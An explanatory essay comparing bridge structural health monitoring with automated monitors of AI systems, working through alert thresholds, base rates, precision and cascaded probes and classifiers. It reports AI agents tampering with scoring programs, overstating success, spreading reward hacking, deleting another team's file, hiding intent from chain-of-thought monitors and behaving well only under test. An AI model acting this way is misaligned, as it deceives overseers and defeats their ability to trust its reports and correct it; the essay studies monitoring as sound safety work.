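# Lessons from structural health monitoring for automated monitors of AI systems

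## How bridges are monitored and how AI systems are monitored

Structural health monitoring uses sensors fixed to a structure to detect damage or a change in how the structure behaves. Figueiredo and Brownjohn write in *Three decades of statistical pattern recognition paradigm for SHM of bridges* that the term appeared around the late 1980s and borrows from medicine, with instruments replacing the stethoscope and engineers replacing doctors. They define damage as a change in the material or geometry of a bridge's components that harms the bridge's performance or safety, now or later.

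Similarly, an AI monitor is an automated system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags what looks unsafe, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. In both fields, the monitoring system occasionally issues an alert because a measurement has crossed a set limit, and the alert then requires a response. Bridge engineers have used such systems for about three decades, with mixed results, while AI companies have used them for a few years.

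### From a sensor to an engineer's decision

In the United States, the evaluation of a bridge still starts with a periodic inspection, usually visual, under national standards, according to *Challenges in Bridge Health Monitoring* (Rizzo and Enshaeian, 2021). Sensors that run continuously are meant to catch flaws that start or become critical between inspections. They supplement inspection on only a few of the country's more than 600,000 highway bridges. Rizzo and Enshaeian identified at least 60 with active or discontinued monitoring programmes, in addition to nine major bridges on an earlier list.

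The common instruments are simple. A strain gauge measures how far steel or concrete stretches or shortens under load. An accelerometer measures vibration, a tilt meter measures rotation, and an acoustic sensor detects the sound a material makes as it cracks. Most systems combine several types and also record temperature, wind or traffic, which also affect the readings.

Figueiredo and Brownjohn write that "sensors cannot measure damage". The same sentence appears in a list of axioms that Keith Worden and colleagues published in 2007 and that the monitoring group at UC San Diego reproduces. Another of the axioms holds that any assessment of damage requires comparing two states of the system, so an engineer infers damage from the difference between them.

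An accelerometer under the deck of a road bridge records the span's acceleration many times a second as lorries cross. Software then extracts a feature, a number that should change if the bridge is damaged. This is often the natural frequency, the rate at which the span vibrates after being disturbed. In the simplest model, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the frequency is f = (1/2π)√(k/m), so a span that lost a tenth of its stiffness would vibrate about 5% more slowly. On a real bridge, the drop depends on where the damage is and how the bridge rests on its supports. Bacha, Puppio and colleagues (2026) add in *Dynamic Response-Based Bridge Monitoring and Structural Assessment* that frequency alone gives little information about where the damage is.

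The software then compares the new frequency with a baseline, the record of the bridge's normal behaviour. If the difference passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert. Early systems took their thresholds from the control charts used in factory quality control, which signal an alarm when a statistic passes its control limit. Engineers on construction sites call their thresholds review levels and alarm levels.

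Bacha and colleagues advise bridge owners to respond to an alert with an inspection or further analysis, and not to treat it as a verdict on the bridge's condition. If the follow-up confirms the problem, someone has to decide whether to keep the bridge open or close it. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* that a late warning exposes the public to a collapse, while a needless one disrupts traffic and uses up scarce maintenance money.

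Some systems come close to measuring damage directly. Sandia Lab News' *Real-time structural health monitoring to detect bridge cracks* describes eight sensors that Sandia National Laboratories and a sensor manufacturer fitted to a US bridge. The sensors alert maintenance engineers when a crack appears or grows long enough to need repair, though presumably only at the spots where somebody expected a crack. For a bridge as a whole, Figueiredo and Brownjohn concede that monitoring cannot yet reliably determine whether damage is present, and that a large volume of research has produced relatively few routine applications.

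### From an exchange to a block

Monitoring a language model involves much the same steps as monitoring a bridge. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. Suppose a user asks a Beam agent, which can execute commands and use other software, to write a program that steals passwords. For every token (a word or piece of a word), Beam computes long lists of numbers called activations, which correspond to the sensor readings from a bridge. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of its text, condenses them, combines them with a running summary of the earlier tokens, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alert at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold, which can be partway through the request. If Beam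 then refuses, the score should fall again so that the refusal can be sent.

The probe also has a baseline, though of a different sort. Alfano and colleagues ran it over recorded harmless sessions and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of them. But they had also trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation, harmful and harmless, and bridge engineers have no comparable labelled data. According to the San Diego list, a system can learn from unlabelled data that something has changed and where, but it generally needs labelled examples to identify the type of damage and its severity. Labelled damage data from full-scale bridges is so scarce that many studies train on simulations and laboratory specimens instead.

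At its 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in sessions that were not used in its training. A monitor that used a second language model, Kimi K3, to read the text caught 72.7%. A language model also assigned the labels, and it left a chunk unlabelled whenever its lines of questioning led to different answers, so these figures are probably least informative about borderline cases.

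Companies use three common kinds of monitor, often together. Classifiers on inputs and outputs read the text entering and leaving the model. They can be accurate, but running a separate classifier adds computation and delay to every check. Probes avoid most of this by reusing numbers the model has already computed. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed when the probe ran on an extra processor. Google has added probes to its Gemini models in production, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines classifiers and probes in its Constitutional Classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check.

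The remaining kind of monitor is a language model that reads an agent's whole transcript, including the instructions, the commands, the results and often the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), such a monitor detected models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several institutions, acknowledges that this method still misses some misbehaviour.

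A bridge alert normally goes to a person, but an AI monitor can act by itself within the conversation, most simply by blocking a request. According to Anthropic's help pages, attempts to extract a Claude model's hidden reasoning are blocked outright, while other blocked requests may go to a different model, with biology and chemistry requests going to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques going to the older Opus 4.8. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote.

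Anthropic's engineers describe two layers of monitoring for coding agents. A probe scans what the agent reads and attaches a warning to content that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A transcript classifier then judges each action before it runs, in place of a human approver. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the decision goes back to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company made this system the default on most plans because it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests.

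### Four rates

Each case that a bridge monitor or an AI monitor checks falls into one of four categories. In the invented counts below, a monitor checks 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are actually harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all checked cases in which the harm is present, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, 90 in 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 999 in 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 90 in 1,089, or about 8%.

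The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This monitor is wrong about only one harmless exchange in a hundred, yet more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. Precision depends on both the monitor and the base rate, so it can change when the traffic changes even if the monitor does not. The 5% in the Beam study is a false positive rate, which Alfano and colleagues measured on harmless sessions they describe as challenging. It does not predict the precision or the number of false alerts in ordinary use.

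False positive rates can affect what customers are charged. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, but only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

### Where the two fields differ

A bridge behaves the same way with or without sensors, but an AI system may behave differently when it is monitored. OpenAI found that training a model with penalties for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning taught it to hide its intent and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. Even without such training, a model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which would make the results unreliable. Unlike corrosion, people who attack AI systems also change their methods when a monitor stops them.

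AI systems also change far faster than bridges. A bridge should last more than a hundred years, and most of its deterioration is slow, while AI companies retrain or replace their models every few months. Anthropic's help pages from autumn 2026, for example, mention Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A probe is tied to one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe or at least a new test. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) caution in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a change of prompt, policy, model or tool may invalidate evidence collected earlier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that monitoring signals become hard to keep up to date as models and users evolve together.

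Bridge and AI monitors also differ in volume. A bridge system watches one structure that may never be seriously damaged, while a monitor on a popular AI service checks millions of exchanges a day. At the 1% false positive rate in the table, ten million harmless exchanges a day would produce 100,000 false alerts, more than any team could read. This partly explains why AI monitors block or reroute on their own. The high volume also means a company can learn within days how often its monitor fires, whereas a bridge owner might wait years.

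Monitors of AI systems are much easier to test than monitors of bridges. Figueiredo and Brownjohn report that a lack of validation on real structures has held bridge monitoring back, especially because bridges are one of a kind and their damage develops slowly. Engineers also cannot repeat a damage test on the same girder. Alfano and colleagues, by contrast, took recorded attacks on Beam by the security company Gray Swan and replayed them with the probe in place. The estimated share of successful attacks fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, if an attack counts as blocked when the probe flags it by the end of the response. They could easily repeat this test after every adjustment. However, a replay does not show how attackers would respond to the probe, so it probably overstates the probe's effectiveness.

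### Earlier comparisons

Hardly anyone has compared structural health monitoring with the monitoring of AI systems. The closest direct comparison is in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement tells the story of Titan, a carbon-fibre submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them in response to people who said the hull would fail. In 2018 the company's director of marine operations objected that monitoring was not enough when the hull could fail in milliseconds, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the instruments recorded a permanent change in strain. OceanGate continued the dives, and in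 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

According to the supplement, OceanGate had measurements but no theory of which ones were dangerous, and AI companies are in the same position. OceanGate is one case, picked by writers who oppose building superintelligence, and the comparison fits some monitors better than others. A company can decide in advance that a request for a password stealer is harmful. It is much less clear what to conclude from an unexplained shift in a model's internal activity, so the comparison with the strain reading seems fair there.

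Other work addresses the question indirectly. Pan and colleagues apply the standard methods of reliability engineering to AI, including sequential monitoring (checking readings as they arrive), and warn that successive readings from an AI system depend on one another in ways that make simple statistical tests unreliable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from disasters in aviation, nuclear power and finance, and blame organisations more than components. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists ways AI monitoring fails, such as logs that stop without notice and staff who ignore warnings after too many false ones, and gives short examples from railways and building ventilation. *AI Maintenance* (2023) uses cars as its example.

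Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI safety can borrow much from fields like bridge engineering. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he points out that a bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge has to do, which is to stay up and to sway no more than a set amount under a given load and wind. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. A monitor needs less than a full specification, since it only has to recognise what is forbidden, and Alfano and colleagues turned a policy on hacking into a fixed series of questions. But Byrnes argues that a capable system held to the letter of a list of prohibitions will find the loopholes, and that nobody yet knows how to engineer a system to follow the list's spirit.

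## Setting an alert threshold when real failures are rare

Even when a company can say exactly what it forbids, its monitor has to find a few harmful exchanges among millions of harmless ones. Bridge monitoring has the same difficulty, since most bridges are sound on most days. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but also means missing more real failures.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

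Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For alerts, it gives the precision from the other three rates. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Among N cases, bN are real, and the monitor flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts cancels N:

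precision = bd / (bd + f(1 − b))

*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (Plevris, 2024) describes a hypothetical city where drones photograph every building and software checks the pictures for damage. One building in 1,000 is damaged. The software detects 98% of the damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 buildings, it therefore flags 98 damaged ones and 4,995 sound ones, a precision of 1.92%.

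A better detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection only raises the precision to 1.96%. The false positive rate matters far more. If d is 1, the formula rearranges to give the false positive rate needed for a chosen precision P:

f = b(1 − P) / (P(1 − b))

For 90% precision in Plevris's city, the software could wrongly flag at most 0.011% of sound buildings, or about one in 9,000.

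The number of false alarms also depends on how many decisions the software makes. Plevris's 5% rate is per building, although the drones take thousands of pictures of each one. If the software judged every picture separately with a 5% rate per picture, it would flag practically every building in the city. Bridges with many sensors have this problem in a milder form. Suppose software checks each of a bridge's 40 sensors once a day with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The number of sensors and the schedule are assumptions, but the 0.3% is the target of a monitoring project in Iowa. It is close to the share of normally distributed readings that lie more than three standard deviations from their average.

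That makes 14,600 checks a year and about 44 false alerts. If the sensors err independently, the chance of at least one false alert on any given day is 1 − 0.997⁴⁰, or 11%. If we also assume that the bridge develops one real, detectable fault every ten years, its engineers will see roughly 440 false alerts for each real one.

Only the 11% figure assumes that the sensors are independent. If the sensors always crossed their limits together, for example on very cold nights, the yearly total would still average 44 alerts, but they would all arrive on about one day a year. Real bridges presumably fall between these two cases.

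The engineers could move the limit from three standard deviations to four. With normally distributed readings, that would leave about one false alert a year. But if damage shifted a sensor's average reading by three standard deviations, its readings would cross the old limit on half of all days and the new one on only 16%.

Suppose a monitor checks ten million exchanges a day on an AI service, and one in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. These numbers are all assumed, though the false positive rate matches a refusal rate that Anthropic has published. Each day, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of the 5,090 alerts are real. At an assumed five minutes per alert, reading them all would take 424 hours, a full day's work for 53 people.

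### Weighing a false alert against a miss

Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on what an alert triggers. Cappello (2016) wrote that it was still unclear how a responsible manager should make decisions from bridge monitoring data, and applied expected utility theory to the problem. In the theory's simplest form, the manager should choose the action with the lower expected cost.

Let p be the probability that the bridge is damaged, given the latest reading. Let F be the cost of a false alert and M the cost of a miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alert is the cheaper choice when

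p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the damage is real. According to Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before the reading, b / (1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L. This ratio is how many times more probable the reading is on a damaged bridge than on a sound one. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule for raising an alert:

L > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

The monitor should alert when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against damage multiplied by the loss from a false alert and divided by the loss from a miss, M. M should include only the loss that an alert would prevent, minus the loss incurred by responding. If an alert would come too late to prevent any loss, M is zero.

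The rule gives different thresholds for different responses. The table below uses invented costs and a constant base rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Response | Cost of a false alert | Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an exchange | $1 | $10,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Have a person review an exchange | $10 | $10,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Inspect a bridge | $5,000 | $50 million | 10 | 0.01% |
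| Close a bridge | $500,000 | $50 million | 1,000 | 1% |

Automatic blocking can require much weaker evidence than human review, because a wrongly blocked user loses little and a reviewer's time is expensive. Review should probably require even stronger evidence than the table suggests, since a reviewer often reads an exchange after the user has received the answer, when less of the harm can be prevented. For the same bridge, closure requires a hundred times as much evidence as inspection. Construction sites similarly set separate levels for review and alarm.

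Low precision alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a monitor. An alert from the AI monitor above has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.0005, or 1,800, which is enough for any response in the table. At the table's prices, reviewing all 5,090 alerts would cost about $51,000 and avert $900,000 of harm, if the reviewers acted in time. The software in Plevris's example cuts a list of 100,000 buildings to 5,093 and keeps 98 of the 100 damaged ones. An inspector could use that list to decide which buildings to check, though being on it is not enough reason to evacuate a building. Plevris's claim that a probability below 2% "practically gives no value to any decision maker" therefore seems too strong.

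A review team may not have 53 people. It can then rank the alerts by score and read from the top until the day ends, so staffing sets the threshold. The team can still use the cost rule to work out how much harm reading the remaining alerts would have averted, and so whether hiring more reviewers would be worth the expense.

The least certain number in the calculation is usually M, the harm from a miss. Nobody knows how much harm results from letting through one request that might contribute to a biological weapon, and a tenfold error in M shifts the threshold tenfold. Companies can still reason about which way to move the threshold. A more capable model makes each miss more harmful, so the threshold should fall. For its model Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on hacking requests because the model's hacking abilities had increased, and accepted that this would block some harmless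 requests.

The choice of threshold also depends on who bears the losses from false alarms and missed failures. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Bolognani, 2018) describes a bridge where Malcolm decides whether to close it after an incident, and Ophelia, the owner, decides whether to pay for sensors. If they weigh the outcomes differently, the sensors can have negative value for Ophelia, meaning she would pay to stop Malcolm from using them. This could happen if Malcolm feared blame for a collapse so much that he closed the bridge on readings she thought harmless. AI companies, their customers and the public are in a similar position, because a company loses business when it blocks too much, but the public may suffer most of the harm when it blocks too little.

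### Waiting for repeated exceedances

A damaged bridge stays damaged until somebody repairs it, so its monitor can often wait for more readings. If a sensor on a damaged bridge crosses its limit on 16% of days, the first crossing will come, on average, within about a week. Waiting also helps separate real damage from noise, because random errors seldom come in quick succession.

Kamali, Quqa and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing false alarms in structural health monitoring systems by exploiting time information*, turned this idea into a procedure called the Binomial Distribution Classifier. It has four steps:

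1. For every new reading, the software computes a damage index, which is the distance of the bridge's natural frequencies from their baseline average, relative to how much they normally vary. With a single frequency, the index is just the number of standard deviations from the average.
2. The software compares the index with a threshold that 5% of the baseline readings exceed. A first exceedance opens an observation window but does not yet raise an alert.
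3. After each further reading, the software counts the exceedances in the window and calculates how likely at least that many would be on a sound bridge.
4. If this probability falls below a limit, such as 1%, the monitor raises an alert. If the window reaches its maximum length first, the monitor closes it and goes back to waiting.

The third step uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials. The probability of at least s exceedances in w readings, with an exceedance on the first, is f × P(X ≥ s − 1), where X counts the exceedances in the other w − 1 readings. With f at 5%, a second exceedance immediately after the first has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and triggers an alert. If the second comes on the fifth reading, the probability is 0.93%, which is still below the limit. On the sixth it is 1.13%, so an alert requires a third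 exceedance. With a maximum of nine readings, the procedure amounts to alerting on two exceedances in the first five readings or three in nine.

Kamali and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which 5% of readings from a sound structure and 62.05% of readings from a damaged one exceeded the threshold. About a fifth of the windows on the sound structure ended in an alert, compared with nearly every window on the damaged one. They multiplied each structure's original rate by its share of windows that ended in an alert, which lowered the false positive rate to 1.06% and left the detection rate almost the same at 61.78%.

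An owner can also use the gain to catch more damage. When Kamali and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 11.52% of the sound readings exceeded it, detection rose to 74.70% and the false positive rate only to 1.25%. They suggest starting from the number of false alerts the owner will accept. If the owner takes one reading a day and accepts one false alert in 100 days, the false positive rate can be as high as 1%, and the owner can choose the probability limit and window length to stay below that.

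The next test used a simulated steel truss with ten readings a day. During a year without damage, 182 readings crossed the threshold, about one every two days. The classifier reduced these to 19 false alerts. In the following year, when one bar was 10% less stiff, 872 of the 906 windows ended in a correct alert.

Another test used data from the KW51 bridge in Leuven, Belgium, which engineers had strengthened in 2019. With the strengthened bridge treated as normal, the classifier raised no alerts from 134 exceedances and recognised the earlier, weaker state throughout. This result is less convincing than it looks because the same period that produced no false alerts supplied the baseline. The test's stated probability limit of 5.3% also cannot be right, because the classifier's formula gives a lone exceedance a probability of 5%, which would already raise an alert.

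All of these tests involved abrupt changes of moderate or large size. The method takes up to a full window to respond, which is too slow for a hull that can fail in milliseconds, like OceanGate's. It can also be too slow for AI systems. If a model writes a password stealer, the harm may be done in a single exchange, before a monitor that relies on repeated requests can raise an alert.

However, AI monitors do something similar within an exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a whole conversation could not be flagged because of one odd token. Averaging over far fewer or far more tokens worked less well. It also makes sense to count exceedances per account. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions the option of watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers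 and investigating them more closely. If false alerts were independent and occurred in 0.05% of exchanges, about one in 21,000 harmless users would have two or more in 20 exchanges.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade is the other common remedy. It runs every case through a check that takes few resources, then runs only the suspicious cases through a better check that takes more. Bridge owners already do this when they send an inspector after an alert.

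Anthropic built its own cascade, Constitutional Classifiers++, to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe runs while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, a classifier retrained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's request together with the answer. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and refuses only if the result is high enough.

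Under the cost rule, the first threshold can be low because a false alert from the probe uses little computing and the user normally notices nothing. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, so about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges passed the second check.

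Anthropic compares this 0.05% with 0.38% for the original classifiers, a fall of 87%. It reports that the added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The reduction in computation is well supported, but the fall in refusals is harder to interpret. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals when Anthropic added the original classifiers to a model. In the 5,000 conversations tested, that is about 19 more refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design for comparison, and their measurements give a different result.

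| System | Computing cost (rebuilt older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the rebuilt system's, but slightly higher than those of the two intermediate designs. The systems guarded different models at different times, so small differences may mean little. Still, most of the drop from 0.38% seems to predate the cascade. The cascade mainly reduced the computation needed for monitoring. In the two-classifier version, the first classifier checked all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation, so replacing it with a probe that needs almost none removed most of the total. The final system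 also had the lowest rate of serious failures when Anthropic paid people to break it, so the savings do not appear to have come from missing more attacks.

### When errors are shared

Repeated readings and cascades both rely on multiplying probabilities. This is valid only if an error on one check doesn't make an error on the next more likely.

For example, suppose each stage of an idealised two-stage cascade detects 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it. The first stage wrongly flags 5.5% of the harmless exchanges it receives, and the second wrongly flags 0.9%. If their errors are independent, the cascade detects 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones, the same rates as the AI monitor in the earlier example. Out of ten million exchanges, about 550,000 harmless ones reach the second stage, which flags about 5,000 of them.

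Now suppose the second stage tends to misclassify the same harmless exchanges as the first, and flags 10% of those it receives. False alerts rise to 55,000 and precision drops from 1.8% to 0.16%. A second stage that always gave the same results as the first would remove no false alerts.

The Z24 bridge in Switzerland shows the same problem with repeated readings. Engineers monitored it normally for months, then damaged it on purpose before its demolition in 1998. Kamali and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of baseline readings exceeded it. They deliberately did not correct for temperature, which changes a bridge's frequencies. In a later period, when the bridge was still undamaged, 23% of readings exceeded the threshold.

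The probability limit was also very strict, at 1 in 100,000. Even so, nearly half of the windows opened in that later period ended in a false alert. If the 23% had been scattered at random, only about 2% of windows would have. Exceedances that share a cause, such as weather, tend to come in runs, and the classifier treats a run as evidence of damage. The procedure still halved the false positive rate, to about 11%, but the detection rate fell from 67% to 59%.

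Something similar could happen when an AI company counts alerts per account. For example, a toxicologist might ask about poisons every working day. If a classifier wrongly flags one of her questions, it will probably wrongly flag the next one too, so her tenth alert adds little evidence of misuse beyond the first.

The remedy is to combine checks that make different mistakes. Plevris recommends following up an image with another method, such as ultrasonic testing, vibration analysis or a visit by an engineer. An image check that mistakes a stain for a crack will repeat the error on a new image, but an ultrasonic test does not depend on the stain's colour. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing a probe with a classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers.

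However, this correlation comes from attempts to get harmful answers, so it is weak evidence about false alerts on ordinary traffic. The probe and the classifiers were also trained on the same kind of synthetic data, which Anthropic generated from a written list of what it allows and forbids. If the list wrongly allows or forbids something, both stages will probably make the same mistake.

### Anthropic's retuning of Fable 5

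Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says this was intentional. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to the less capable Opus 5, so a user who wanted help reading a lab result still got an answer. This makes a false alert less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost rule.

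On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that cut these switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. The team had rewritten the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Raising a classifier's threshold lets through more harmful requests along with harmless ones, whereas retraining can in principle make it better at telling them apart.

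The announcement does not give enough information to tell how far the update did so. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it does not report the detection rate before or after the update, or the absolute number of switches.

Suppose the old classifier flagged 200,000 harmless exchanges and 95 of 100 harmful ones, and the new one flags 30,000 harmless exchanges. Total alerts fall by 85% whether the new classifier catches 95 harmful exchanges or only 60, but in the second case misses rise from 5 to 40. These counts are made up, but the result holds whenever harmful requests are rare, because the number of alerts then depends almost entirely on harmless traffic and contains practically no information about misses. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish results from running both versions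 on a fixed set of harmful requests. This seems feasible, since it published comparable test results for Constitutional Classifiers++, although too much detail could help attackers.

Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it is unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers access through separate programmes. The cost rule also supports this approach, because harm is presumably much less likely among verified scientists than among anonymous users, and the threshold should be higher when harm is less likely.

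### The base rate depends on the model

So far the base rate has been an assumption, but there are now measurements of misbehaviour by AI agents, and they vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

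Suppose a company runs one fixed monitor on both extremes, and the monitor flags 90% of runs with cheating and 1% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 80. The monitor would flag 72 of those and 99 honest runs, so its precision (the share of flagged runs that involved cheating) would be 42%. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat in 6,280 of 10,000 runs. The monitor would flag 5,652 of those and 37 honest runs, for a precision of 99%.

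The monitor has far higher precision on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats more, but it would also miss 628 cases of cheating by that model and only 8 by GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that switches to a better-behaved model should expect a larger share of its alerts to be false. The same calculation suggests that a bridge owner should expect a larger share of alerts to be real after an earthquake or a flood.

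These precision figures apply only to traffic like Gray Swan's test runs, which probably contain more opportunities to cheat than a normal working day. Cheating rates also vary between tests. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

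Rates in real use can be much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of the sessions in a public collection, but in only 0.1% of Transluce's own. The assumed monitor would have a precision of 62% at the first rate and 8% at the second. The two collections involved different users, tasks and mixes of models, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

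Zhang's figures also come from a monitor, a language model that judged each transcript against written criteria. When behaviour is this rare, the judge's false positives could account for much of the measured rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions, more than half of the 1.8% would be errors. The judge flagged only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions, so its false positive rate there cannot be much higher than that. The rate may be higher on the public sessions, where the work was different.

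Even for a single model, the base rate can change within hours. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed agents in networks of 256 where they could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The odds against cheating were therefore about 1.3 to 1 in the first group and 49 to 1 in the second. Under the cost rule, a company that confirms one case of cheating should lower the threshold for the neighbouring agents by a factor of nearly 40.

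## False alerts caused by weather, traffic and changes in use

A false positive rate measured in one set of conditions can be wrong in another. A cold week can push an undamaged bridge's readings past a threshold they rarely crossed in spring. Similarly, an unchanged AI monitor may raise more false alerts when customers start sending longer documents or asking about different subjects.

### Why a sound bridge's readings change

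A bridge vibrates in several patterns, called modes, each with its own natural frequency. The bridge's stiffness and mass set these frequencies, and both can change without damage. Asphalt stiffens as it cools, so a cold road surface adds stiffness to the deck. Below freezing, water in the ground, the abutments (the supports at the ends) and the ballast under railway tracks turns to ice and stiffens the bridge further.

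Salcher and Adam (2016) write that temperature has little effect on natural frequencies above freezing but a large effect below it, where the frequencies sometimes change in sudden steps. They cite a railway bridge whose first natural frequency rose by 12% in frost and second by 20%.

Warmth can also make a bridge stiffer. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) describes an overpass whose sideways vibration rises from 4 Hz to around 5 Hz in summer, probably because the temperature affects how the ground and abutments hold the structure. Engineers therefore can't apply one bridge's temperature correction to another.

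Traffic adds mass to a bridge, which lowers its frequencies. In a simple mass-on-a-spring model, a 40-tonne lorry on an 800-tonne span would lower the frequency by 2.4%, though the real effect depends on where the lorry is. Wind mainly changes how hard the bridge shakes. Concrete bridges tend to vibrate at slightly lower frequencies when they shake harder, and the frequencies are difficult to measure when a bridge hardly shakes at all.

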